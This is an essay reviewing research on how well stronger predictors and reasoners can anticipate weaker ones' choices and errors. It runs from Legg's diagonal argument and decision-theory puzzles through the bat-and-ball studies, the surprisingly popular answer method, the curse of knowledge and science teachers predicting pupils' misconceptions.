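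Every such predictor fails on at least one sequence that is easy to describe. Each digit of this sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the previous digits. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. For example, take a predictor that always predicts the digit that has appeared more often so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. It starts with 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. There is now a tie, so it predicts 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time even though the pattern is simple.

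A program that prints this contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its predictions. Legg uses this to show that powerful predictors must be complex. Suppose a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence whose shortest program has at most $n$ bits. It can't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must need more than $n$ bits. But the sequence needs only a constant number of bits more than $p$ does, so

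$$K(p) \ge n - c,$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program for the predictor and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$.

Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and stores the number of them that will print forever. At each step it waits until that many programs have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. For $n = 100$, storing this number takes about 114 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

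Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a single method that learns to predict any deterministic human error, because Legg found that the troublesome sequences take extremely long to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the $n$th digit within $2^n$ steps. For the hundredth digit, that allows about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ steps. A machine running a thousand trillion steps a second would need 40 million years to use them up, far longer than any person spends on a sum. The short predictor would be useless in practice, however, since at the hundredth digit it has to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each.

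In practice, a person could defy a predictor, much as the contrary sequence does, if the predictor announced its forecasts. A much weaker mind can't work out those forecasts itself, but if the predictor announces that the girl will write 26, she can easily write something else. An unlimited predictor would have to keep its forecasts from her, or at least account for how she would react to them.

### The combination lock

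Some behaviour appears only in circumstances that an observer may never see. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995), Freund, Kearns and colleagues studied learning programs that play simple opponents over many rounds. Some of these opponents are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's state determines its move, and the learner's move determines the machine's next state. In a game they call "contract", each side plays 0 or 1, and the learner earns a point only if both play 1, just as a contract needs two signatures.

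One opponent works like a combination lock, an example that Freund and colleagues credit to Fortnow and Whang. Suppose it has 21 states and plays 0 in all of them except the last, which it enters only after the learner makes one particular sequence of 20 moves. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If someone chose the combination at random and the lock resets after every attempt, a failed attempt rules out one sequence and reveals nothing about the others. The learner, however intelligent, will need about half a million attempts on average, and possibly more than a million. With $n$ states there are $2^{n-1}$ sequences, so each extra state doubles the number to search.

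Yet this lock is very easy to predict. It plays 0 every time until it opens, so someone who always forecast 0 could be right for millions of rounds. The lock is therefore consistent with Solomonoff's bound, which counts only errors about what actually happens. Freund and colleagues explain that Fortnow and Whang found an efficient way to play against any finite automaton in "penny-matching", a game in which the learner earns a point for matching the opponent's move.

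Adding randomness makes even penny-matching hard. Suppose the lock tosses a fair coin to choose its move in every state except the last, where it always plays 1. The learner will match about half the lock's moves and may take an enormous number of rounds to find the last state, where it could match them all. Freund and colleagues did find an efficient method for learning to play any game against automata of this kind, provided that a random series of moves is likely to visit every state reasonably quickly.

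A pupil can have a similarly hidden error. She might subtract whole numbers correctly for years while holding a false belief about negative numbers that would affect her answer only to a question nobody has asked her. An observer who knows where pupils usually go wrong can ask that question immediately, but without that knowledge, even an extremely capable observer may have to try many questions.

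### Whether prediction pays

A player can know everything about a weaker opponent and still gain little from it. Freund and colleagues describe opponents in the contract game that agree only if the learner has recently made a sacrifice, meaning that it played 0 when the opponent played 1. Suppose an opponent plays 1 only if there was a sacrifice one or two rounds ago, and the game begins as if one had just taken place. A player who knows this rule can predict every move. But if she takes every available point, she will earn two points and then no more. The best she can do is alternate between sacrificing and collecting, which earns her a point in half of the rounds.

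In some games, the stronger player's ability to adapt even benefits her opponent. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet analysed repeated games between a player without computational limits and one who has to use a connected finite automaton. "Connected" means that the machine can get from any state to any other, so it can't punish an early mistake forever. They proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that serves her at least as well as any other whichever machine she faces. The weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" her.

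Suppose a couple choose between football and the opera every evening. If they go to football together, he gets 2 points and she gets 1. At the opera together, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. He uses a one-state machine that always chooses football. She quickly works out what it does, and her best reply is to go to football every evening, so he gets twice as many points as she does. His plan works because he can rely on her to learn the machine's behavior and adapt. If she were slow to notice, he would spend many evenings alone and get no points for them.

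This doesn't work in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet showed that in these games the unlimited player can hold the automaton to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent. In matching pennies, for example, she can learn any fixed rule a finite machine uses to choose heads or tails, and then win almost every round.

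*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which an agent does poorly even though it predicts its opponent perfectly. A human and a computer agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but he has heard that it is an excellent predictor. He writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does. Soares and Fallenstein call it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

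The same difficulty arises in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In this version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's program, learns what is in the closed box, and takes both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The predictor can't simulate the agent in the same detail, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and can deduce that it will take both boxes. It leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that predictably took only the closed box would get $1,000,000.

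The predictor isn't weaker in every respect. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an essay on decision theory, describes a formal version in which the agent has more computing power but the predictor has stronger logical axioms, which allow it to prove what the agent will do. In both the number game and the box problem, the stronger agent's predictions are correct, but it does badly because the other party knows how it will respond to those predictions.

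Some philosophers would say that the agent in the box problem makes no mistake, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and leaving $1,000 behind can't help. On their view, the problem rewards a different kind of agent. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists similarly think it is rational to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against a perfect copy of oneself. In that game, two players would both do better if both cooperated, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein object that causal decision theory, which underlies this view, would recommend changing an agent into one that cooperates if the change could be made before anyone copied it. The theory therefore seems a poor guide to building agents, since it recommends building ones that don't follow it.

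Their preferred remedy is for an agent to choose a policy, a rule for responding to whatever it observes, instead of waiting for an observation and then choosing the best action. For example, a blackmailer may threaten a trading program if he predicts that it would pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, but he has no reason to threaten it if he predicts that it would refuse. The agent in the number game already chooses a policy, yet it still writes 1, because it deduces the human's 9 while choosing and treats the 9 as settled.

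*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing the policy even earlier. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. After a short run, the agent commits to a policy for using whatever it works out later. In the box problem, it must commit before it can tell what the predictor will decide, and its calculation must be short enough for the predictor to simulate. If both conditions hold, the agent chooses to take only the closed box, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

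The essay itself calls this "just a dirty trick", because it gives no principled way to decide how early to commit. If the agent commits too early, its beliefs may not yet make sense, and if it waits too long, it will already know what the predictor will do. An earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, considers letting the agent decide in several stages, but notes that someone still has to choose the earliest stage to trust.

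Committing early can also lose the agent money when the weaker party makes mistakes. Suppose the agent in the number game commits to writing 5 whatever it predicts. A human who understands this will write 5, and each will receive $5. If the human misunderstands and writes 9, both will get nothing, whereas an agent that used its prediction of the mistake would have got $1.

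## Bat and ball: solvers predicting non-solvers

Unlike an unlimited predictor and the pupil it watches, people who solve a puzzle have a lot in common with people who fail it, and researchers can ask each group what it expects of the other. The best-known results concern this problem: A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

If the ball costs $x$ cents, then $x + (x + 100) = 110$, so the ball costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Ten cents is a lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind first and that people must override to reach the right one.

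In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Frederick asked people who had tried the puzzle what share of the other respondents would solve it. Those who had answered 10 cents estimated 92%, and those who had answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Both estimates were much too high, but the solvers' estimate was closer.

Frederick's explanation is that solvers usually think of the lure first and then reject it. Some had crossed out 10 cents in the margin next to their final answer of 5, but nobody had crossed out 5 in favour of 10. Solvers therefore know both answers and can guess that some people will stop at the first. People who stop there know only one answer, so the puzzle seems to them too easy to get wrong. This resembles Plato's argument about the good judge, except that a solver learns the pattern of the error in seconds instead of decades.

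The puzzle also suits prediction because nearly everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, 10 cents. In the response-time study *Slower is not always better*, 259 answers were this lure and 15 were other wrong answers, so the lure made up about 95% of the errors. If 40% of a group solve the puzzle, someone who predicts 10 cents for every member will be right about 57% of the time. Correct answers in the study also took longer than lured ones, as we would expect from Frederick's explanation.

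A solver who knows both answers still can't work out from the puzzle how many people will stop at the first one. Frederick gave a test of three such puzzles to 3,428 people, mostly students. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved 73% of the puzzles on average, and students at the University of Toledo solved 19%.

### What each group expects of the other

*The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers* (Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, 2013) reports seven studies that tested the explanation. In the first, 86 students at Indiana University took Frederick's test. Besides the bat-and-ball problem, it includes a puzzle that asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The lure is 100 minutes and the right answer is 5. The students then estimated how others had done and guessed the answers most of them had given. The table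 compares students who fell for all three lures with students who solved all three puzzles.

| | Fell for all three lures | Solved all three | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share solving each puzzle | 77–88% | 52–59% | 39% on average |
| Estimated share solving all three | 75% | 38% | 19% |
| Guessed that most others gave the lure | 96–100% | 62–86% | 61% of answers were lures |

The first two rows agree with Frederick. The solvers were still too optimistic, but much less so than the others.

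In the last row, though, the students who fell for the lures did better than the solvers at naming the most common answer. They did so by assuming that everyone had answered as they had, without knowing that the answer was wrong. A lured student who thought that 80% would solve a puzzle was in effect forecasting that 80% would give the lure, which was about 20 points too high. A solver who thought that 55% would solve it and the rest would give the lure was forecasting 45%, which was about 16 points too low. The two groups were similarly accurate in forecasting what people would write, so the solvers' advantage was mostly in knowing which answers were errors.

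Mata and colleagues ran another study to check whether solvers were taking the lure into account or just thought poorly of other people. The puzzles described someone who fits a stereotype and comes from a group whose make-up is given. For example, a woman might sound like a surgeon but belong to a group of 995 nurses and 5 surgeons. In one version the description and the numbers point to different answers, and in the other they point to the same answer, so there is no lure. Participants who had gone by the numbers estimated that 37% of people would get all four puzzles of the first kind right and 81% all four of the second. The actual figures were 13% and 87%. Participants who had gone by the stereotype gave nearly the same estimate for both kinds, 60% and 64%. Only seven participants had gone by the numbers, so their exact estimates are not very reliable, but they correctly expected people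 to do much worse when there was a lure. Mata and colleagues think the lure also explains why their solvers judged others more accurately than top performers do on tests such as grammar, where top performers tend to overrate their peers.

In one study, reading a short explanation of the answers gave people who had failed a test almost all of the solvers' advantage in predicting how others would do. Students at the University of Lisbon who had solved none of Frederick's three puzzles estimated that 70% of people would solve them all. After they read the correct solutions, their estimate fell to 35%, close to the 30% that solvers had given at the start. The true figure among the participants was 21%. Another 30 participants, who had read the puzzles without having to answer them, lowered their estimates in the same way, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to make their own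 mistakes look normal.

Having made the error recently may also help solvers predict how many others will make it. In an online study, Mata and colleagues gave 65 people the bat-and-ball problem with a television and a DVD in place of the bat and ball, then showed it to them again with the crucial words underlined. At the first attempt, 42% solved it. Ten people changed from the lure to the right answer at the second, and their estimate of how many people solve the puzzle fell from 77% to 47.5%. People who had been right from the start had initially estimated 54%, so those who had just made the mistake came closest to the actual rate, though with ten people this could easily be luck.

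### Guessing named people's answers

Predicting one person's answer is more demanding than making an overall estimate. In *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* (2014), Mata and Almeida asked 81 online participants to guess particular people's answers. Each participant saw four puzzles, two with a lure and two in which the first answer that comes to mind is correct. Each puzzle came with a name and a cue about how that person had thought. One participant might read that John had taken quite some time to answer, and another that he had answered almost at once. Other cues described whether the person was busy with a second task, had reconsidered a first answer, or usually trusted gut feelings. Participants wrote down the answer they expected from the person and then gave their own.

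People who solved more of the puzzles with a lure also made better use of the cues on those puzzles, with a correlation of .40. But this held only when the cues suggested careful thought, where the correlation was .60. When they suggested haste, it was close to zero (−.05). Participants who solved both puzzles guessed as expected about three times in four with either kind of cue. Those who solved neither guessed as expected 79% of the time for hasty people and never for careful ones.

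That pattern is less impressive than the correlation of .60 makes it look. A participant who thinks the ball costs 10 cents will write 10 cents for everybody, which counts as a good guess about hasty people. To make a good guess about a careful person, he would have to write 5 cents, an answer he hasn't found. The task therefore guarantees much of the result. John was also not a real person whose answer could be checked, so Mata and Almeida scored a guess as correct if it matched earlier findings about careful and hasty thinkers.

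Their second study dealt with the first of these problems. Fifty new participants only had to say whether each person had answered correctly, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Each participant judged two careful people and two hasty ones. Those who solved all four puzzles expected, on average, 1.8 of the careful pair to be right and 0.6 of the hasty pair. Those who solved none expected 1.6 and 1.5. The non-solvers could have guessed that a hasty person would make a mistake, but they didn't see anything in the puzzles that would lead to one.

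The advantage seems to depend more on whether someone solved a particular puzzle than on what type of person they are. In the first study, 32 participants solved one of the two lured puzzles and missed the other. They guessed as expected 75% of the time on the puzzle they had solved and 38% on the one they had missed. Mata and Almeida conclude that solvers have no special talent for reading people. The later studies provide weaker evidence. A similar comparison in the second study involved only 15 people and gave a borderline result, and only for hasty targets. In a third study, participants estimated how long a person would need to answer correctly, and having solved the puzzle themselves made no difference to their estimates.

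### When the lure never comes to mind

If solvers foresee the error because they nearly made it, a solver who was never tempted should not have the advantage. Mata and colleagues accept this, writing that the advantage comes from having both the intuition and the deliberation, so a person who saw 5 cents immediately would have no reason to rate others below himself. This prediction matters most for the general claim because a much more capable mind might never think of 10 cents.

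Some of the evidence suggests that solvers can predict a wrong answer without having been tempted by it. In the television-and-DVD study, 64% of those who were right both times said that 10 had come to mind, and about a third didn't report it. In Mata and Almeida's first study, between 52% and 78% of solvers, depending on the puzzle, had considered another answer while solving it, and between 62% and 100% could name an answer that other people might give. So on at least one puzzle, every solver could name such an answer, although at least a fifth of them had not considered another answer themselves.

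Mata and Almeida also found that having considered another answer accounted for roughly a fifth of the link between solving the puzzles and guessing well. Controlling for it reduced the link from .40 to .31. Solvers may have forgotten a temptation that lasted half a second, which would make this estimate too low. Still, the figures are consistent with some solvers seeing the trap without having been tempted by it.

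Researchers disagree about how many people solve the bat-and-ball problem without reflection. *Tell Us What You Really Think* describes the standard reading of such puzzles, which counts a tempting wrong answer as unreflective and a correct one as reflective. Meyer and Frederick (2023) reported 59 new studies of the bat-and-ball problem with more than 70,000 participants, and doubted that most correct answers come by intuition. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reviews their work in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* and has studied people thinking aloud as they answer. He puts the rate of correct but unreflective answers at 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end. If he is right, Frederick's explanation doesn't fit many solvers.

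Practice can also teach people to solve the problem immediately. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave participants 100 problems of this type. Among those who learned to avoid the lure, the learning was as likely to come from immediate insight as from careful thought. But people who repeatedly answered 10 cents before learning better probably remember the mistake, so they poorly represent a mind that never made it. A direct test would ask people who immediately answer 5 cents without practice how many others they expect to answer 10 cents.

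A solver who was never tempted by the wrong answer could instead learn how people arrive at it. An experiment by Meyer and Frederick suggested that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. A predictor who knows this rule can apply it to any numbers. In a similar puzzle from Frederick's paper, a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Subtraction gives 24 cents for the bagel, and the right answer is 12, but people miss this puzzle far less often than the one about the bat and ball. The rule identifies the tempting calculation in both puzzles, but a predictor who knows only the rule wouldn't know that round numbers make people much more likely to accept the result.

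Solvers can also underestimate how tempting the wrong answer is. According to Byrd, almost half of Meyer and Frederick's online participants stuck to 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong. A solver who rejects 10 cents after a quick check would probably expect nearly everyone to accept the correction.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The difference between what solvers and non-solvers expect of each other can help a pollster find a correct answer that most people miss. Suppose a pollster who doesn't know the answer asks a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking everyone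 what share of people will say yes. The pollster then chooses the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be outnumbered. The "yes" vote therefore falls short of the average prediction, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues proved that this works for two answers under idealised conditions. They assumed a very large crowd in which everybody votes for the answer they think more likely. The voters all start from the same knowledge, receive some private evidence, and reason perfectly from it. They also know how people would vote if either answer were true, but not which answer is true.

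Let $v$ be the share of people who vote for the true answer, and let $u$ be the share who would vote for it if it were false. The first step is to show that $v$ is larger than $u$. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the true answer given only the shared knowledge, and $r$ its probability given that a randomly chosen person voted for it. People vote for an answer only if their evidence makes it more likely than not, so a vote for the true answer raises its probability and a vote against lowers it. Hence $r > \pi$. Bayes' rule then gives

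$$\frac{v}{u} = \frac{r/(1-r)}{\pi/(1-\pi)} > 1.$$

The second step concerns the predictions. Someone who gives the true answer a probability of $q$ will expect its share of the vote to be

$$qv + (1-q)u = v - (1-q)(v-u).$$

This is less than $v$ unless the person is certain of the truth. If some people vote for the wrong answer, not everybody is certain, so the average prediction of the true answer's share of the vote is too low.

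Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with two invented crowds. One judges whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't), and the other judges whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of "yes" from shared knowledge | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" were true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" were true | 67% | 17% |
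| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are the same in both crowds but the true answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can be right about both. The predictions distinguish the two cases, because "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia.

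Real crowds reason less perfectly, so Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions. Students judged statements about state capitals, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of paintings. Online workers answered true-or-false general knowledge questions. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

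The method worked best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than the majority, compared with only 14% fewer on general knowledge. For four-fifths of the general knowledge questions, the crowd's average prediction lay between 40% and 60%, which suggests that people had little idea what others would say. With such predictions, the method usually gives the same answer as the majority. It also can't help when the available evidence is misleading, because it picks the answer that best fits what the crowd knows. When there are three or more possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, in which case the simple rule doesn't pick a single one. Prelec and colleagues have a more elaborate version for those cases, but it needs further assumptions.

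### Intelligence or information

In the theorem, people who know the answer predict the vote better because they have better information. In the Philadelphia example, "no" voters, who are right, expect 71% to say yes and "yes" voters expect 86%, when the true figure is 67%. Prelec and colleagues assume that everyone in the crowd reasons equally well. Each person's prediction is off by $(1-q)(v-u)$, and $v-u$ is the same for everybody, so one person predicts better than another only if they have a higher $q$, meaning more confidence in the true answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that more intelligent people are better at predicting the answers of less intelligent ones.

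Unlike a question about the name of a capital, the bat-and-ball problem contains everything needed to answer it. Ability helps solvers work out the second answer. However, the Lisbon students who read the solutions made nearly the same estimates as the solvers, so ability seems to have been only one way of getting the answer.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, offer better evidence that the asymmetry extends to reasoning. They asked students at top universities how many times a small circle turns when it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The right answer is 4, because going around the bigger circle adds a turn, and 16 of the 217 students gave it. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the circumferences, and 134 students gave that. The students also named an answer they thought other people might give.

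Kong and colleagues assume, as some theories of guessing games do, that more sophisticated thinkers can reproduce the thinking of less sophisticated ones but not the reverse. They rank the answers so that, as far as possible, people who gave a higher-ranked answer predicted lower-ranked ones. Suppose ten people who answered 4 predicted that others would answer 3, and two who answered 3 predicted 4. The method squares the number of predictions of a lower-ranked answer, so ranking 4 first scores 100 and ranking 3 first scores 4. On the real data, it ranked the correct answer first. It did the same for another question, on which 74 people gave the most popular answer and only three gave the correct one.

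These successes suggest that predictions don't work equally well in both directions, but they don't show that foreseeing a mistake takes superior reasoning. A student who wrongly answered 9 could foresee that others would say 3, because 3 is the obvious answer. And 28 of the students who answered 3 predicted that others would say 6, so people who are wrong can also think of another wrong answer.

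Kong and colleagues allow for people who go straight to the best answer and therefore can't predict all of the lower ones. Such people could also make the surprisingly popular method fail. Suppose 30% of a crowd solve the bat-and-ball problem, and the rest expect 92% to say 10 cents and 8% to say 5. If the solvers expect 62% to say 5 cents, as Frederick's did, the average prediction for that answer is 24%. The actual share, 30%, is higher, so the method picks the right answer. If the solvers have never thought of 10 cents and expect 95% to agree with them, the average prediction rises to 34%, which is above the actual 30%, so the method picks 10 cents.

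## Experts and teachers judging novices

People who know a subject well often no longer think of the wrong answers that tempt beginners. Yet economists have tended to assume that people who know more can work out exactly what people who know less will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and found that better-informed people consistently act as if others shared some of their extra knowledge.

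### The curse of knowledge

Camerer and colleagues define the bias with a formula. Let $X$ be the quantity to forecast, $I_0$ what the less-informed person knows, and $I_1$ what the better-informed person knows, which includes everything in $I_0$. The less-informed person's best forecast is $\mathbb{E}[X \mid I_0]$. The better-informed person should predict exactly that forecast and ignore everything else she knows. Under the curse of knowledge, her prediction is instead

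$$w\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid I_1] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid I_0],$$

where $w$ measures how strong the curse is. If $w = 0$, she has no bias, and if $w = 1$, she assumes that everybody knows what she knows. Suppose that readers of a company report would forecast earnings of $3.40 a share, and the company actually earned $3.60. Someone who knows the actual figure and predicts that the readers will say $3.50 has a $w$ of 0.5.

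In the experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies and predicted their 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and tried to estimate the first group's average prediction. Their estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, even when they could earn a dollar for each estimate within 10% of that average. Another 31 students made the same estimates without seeing the actual earnings and showed no such bias, so the extra information must have caused it.

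One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that buying another company had cost Diamond Shamrock about 30 cents a share in 1979 and should cost less in 1980. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people who know the outcome will expect any reader to notice this remark and add the 30 cents to the 1979 figure. But the remark stands out only because it explains the 1980 result, which those readers hadn't seen.

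Telling participants the right answer after each estimate did not reduce the bias, but it was about half as large when two sets of nine students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Camerer and colleagues think this happened because the least biased traders were slightly more active and the others could learn from their bids. Camerer later auctioned the earnings figures in preliminary experiments, and the results suggested that people will choose to acquire this information even though it is harmful.

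The students in these experiments differed in knowledge but not in reasoning ability. A perfect reasoner who knew what the readers had seen would have a $w$ of zero, so the curse is a weakness in how people use what they know rather than an unavoidable result of knowing more. The experiments don't show whether more intelligent people have less of this weakness.

Elizabeth Newton's doctoral research at Stanford (1990) is the best-known example. She asked people to tap the rhythms of famous songs on a table and predict how often listeners would name the song. The tappers predicted that listeners would succeed about half the time, but the listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps and can't easily imagine the taps without it.

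The curse of knowledge can also affect predictions about false beliefs. Birch and Bloom (2007) gave adults a harder version of the Sally and Anne test. A girl puts her violin in one of four containers and leaves, and another girl moves it and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely the owner was to look in each container first. Those who knew which container held the violin gave that container a higher probability than those who knew only that the violin had moved, but only when the owner had a plausible reason to look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test with many more people and found a considerably smaller effect. Adults therefore seem much better at setting aside their knowledge of where an object is than their knowledge of a tune or a company's results.

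Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, people with some experience, and beginners to predict how long beginners would need to complete a complicated task with a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time most, techniques meant to correct them had little effect, and people with some experience seemed to predict best. We would expect this if people use their own minds as models and do worse as the gap in ability widens. In a second study, participants who were given more training predicted worse than those given less. Warnings don't seem to help much either, since Pohl and Hell (1996) found that telling people about hindsight bias in advance did not reduce it.

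### Misjudging which problems are hard

An expert who overestimates beginners might still know which questions they will find hardest. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments with trivia questions and treats two skills as separate: calibration, which is how close the estimates are to the true percentages, and resolution, which is how well they distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose 80%, 50% and 20% of beginners can answer three questions, and an expert guesses 90%, 70% and 50%. Her calibration is poor because every estimate is too high, but she has ranked the questions correctly. A teacher may need only the ranking to decide what to spend the next lesson on.

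Knowing a subject well can also lead people to misjudge which problems novices find harder. Pupils often solve a simple word problem more easily than the equivalent equation, because they can work through the story informally. Yet Nathan and Petrosino (2003) found that trainee teachers with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. Nathan and Petrosino call this an "expert blind spot". The trainees seem to have confused the order in which a mathematician would organise the subject with the order of difficulty for pupils.

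### Top students and their classmates

Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) is famous for the claim that incompetent people don't recognise their incompetence. Its third study also tested how well good and bad performers judge other people. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test and asked them to estimate their score and their rank among their classmates. A few weeks later, they invited the top and bottom quarters back to mark five other students' tests. These five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and Kruger and Dunning told the students so. The students then looked at their own test again and revised their estimates.

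| | Bottom quarter (17 students) | Top quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Estimated score before marking | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Actual percentile | 10 | 89 |
| Estimated percentile before marking | 61 | 70 |
| Estimated percentile after marking | 65 | 80 |
| Correlation between marks given and true scores | .37 | .66 |
| Total error in marking five tests | 17.4 questions | 9.2 questions |

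Before marking other students' tests, the top students knew almost exactly how many questions they had got right but ranked themselves about 19 percentile points too low. Kruger and Dunning argue that these students assumed most others had given the same correct answers, a mistake known as the false-consensus effect. Seeing five tests closed about half the gap. The bottom students saw equally informative tests but didn't lower their estimates.

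The top students marked more accurately because they knew more grammar and could recognise an error when shown it. This knowledge didn't lead them to expect so many errors, since they overrated their classmates until they saw the tests. Puzzle solvers who have encountered the tempting wrong answer themselves are better at predicting others' errors, but a grammar question may not bring any particular wrong answer to a good student's mind.

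Many researchers doubt Kruger and Dunning's wider conclusion. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) explains their results with two ordinary effects. Most people think they are better than average, and statistical regression occurs because people's estimates of their rank are only loosely related to their scores. In the grammar study, the correlation between these estimates and scores was .19, and the average student claimed to be at the 68th percentile. If every student had said 68, the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 58 points and the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by 21. The real errors were 50 and 19, so students with no insight into their rank would have produced nearly the same pattern.

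According to a Scientific American article, the errors on Kruger and Dunning's logic test look much less dramatic as raw scores. The bottom quarter got 10 questions right out of 20 and the top quarter got 17, and both groups thought they had got about 14. Task difficulty also matters. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found in 2006 that on harder tasks the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst, according to Wikipedia's article *Dunning–Kruger effect*. When a task feels hard, nearly everyone gives themselves a low rank, which happens to be accurate for people who did badly.

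These objections concern how people rank themselves. They weaken the claim that poor performers are unusually unaware of their failings, and they offer another reason why top students initially ranked themselves too low. They don't explain why the top students marked more accurately or why they raised their estimates afterwards. But the evidence on the raised estimates is fairly thin. The bottom students' estimates also rose, by 5 points, which could easily be chance in such a small group, and Kruger and Dunning had no comparison group that gave a second estimate without marking any tests.

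In an interview with Nautilus, Dunning distinguished the Dunning–Kruger effect from the curse of knowledge, which he illustrated with doctors who assume that their patients know where the kidney is.

### What science teachers know about wrong answers

Teachers have the expertise that might cause the curse of knowledge, but they also have a lot of practice with pupils' mistakes. *Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016) describes a study that the two researchers and their colleagues published in 2013. They gave 20 multiple-choice questions on physics and chemistry to 181 American middle-school teachers and their 9,556 pupils. The teachers also had to predict the most common wrong answer to each question.

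For 12 of the questions, at least half of the pupils who were wrong chose the same wrong answer. One of these questions was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns. 17% of pupils knew that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought that it all melts and drips to the bottom of the holder. Teachers answered 82.5% of these 12 questions correctly but predicted the most common wrong answer to only 42.7%.

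Knowing the right answer seemed to help teachers predict pupils' mistakes. Teachers who got a question right predicted the most common mistake 49% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from picking one of the four wrong options at random. Teachers who got the question wrong predicted that mistake 11% of the time. Sadler and Sonnert conclude that knowing the subject is necessary for knowing pupils' misconceptions, but not sufficient.

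The word "necessary" is probably too strong. Most teachers who got a question wrong chose the wrong answer that was most common among pupils. A teacher who believes that the wax all drips down can't identify this as a mistake, but she might still predict her pupils' answers quite well, as did the people who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

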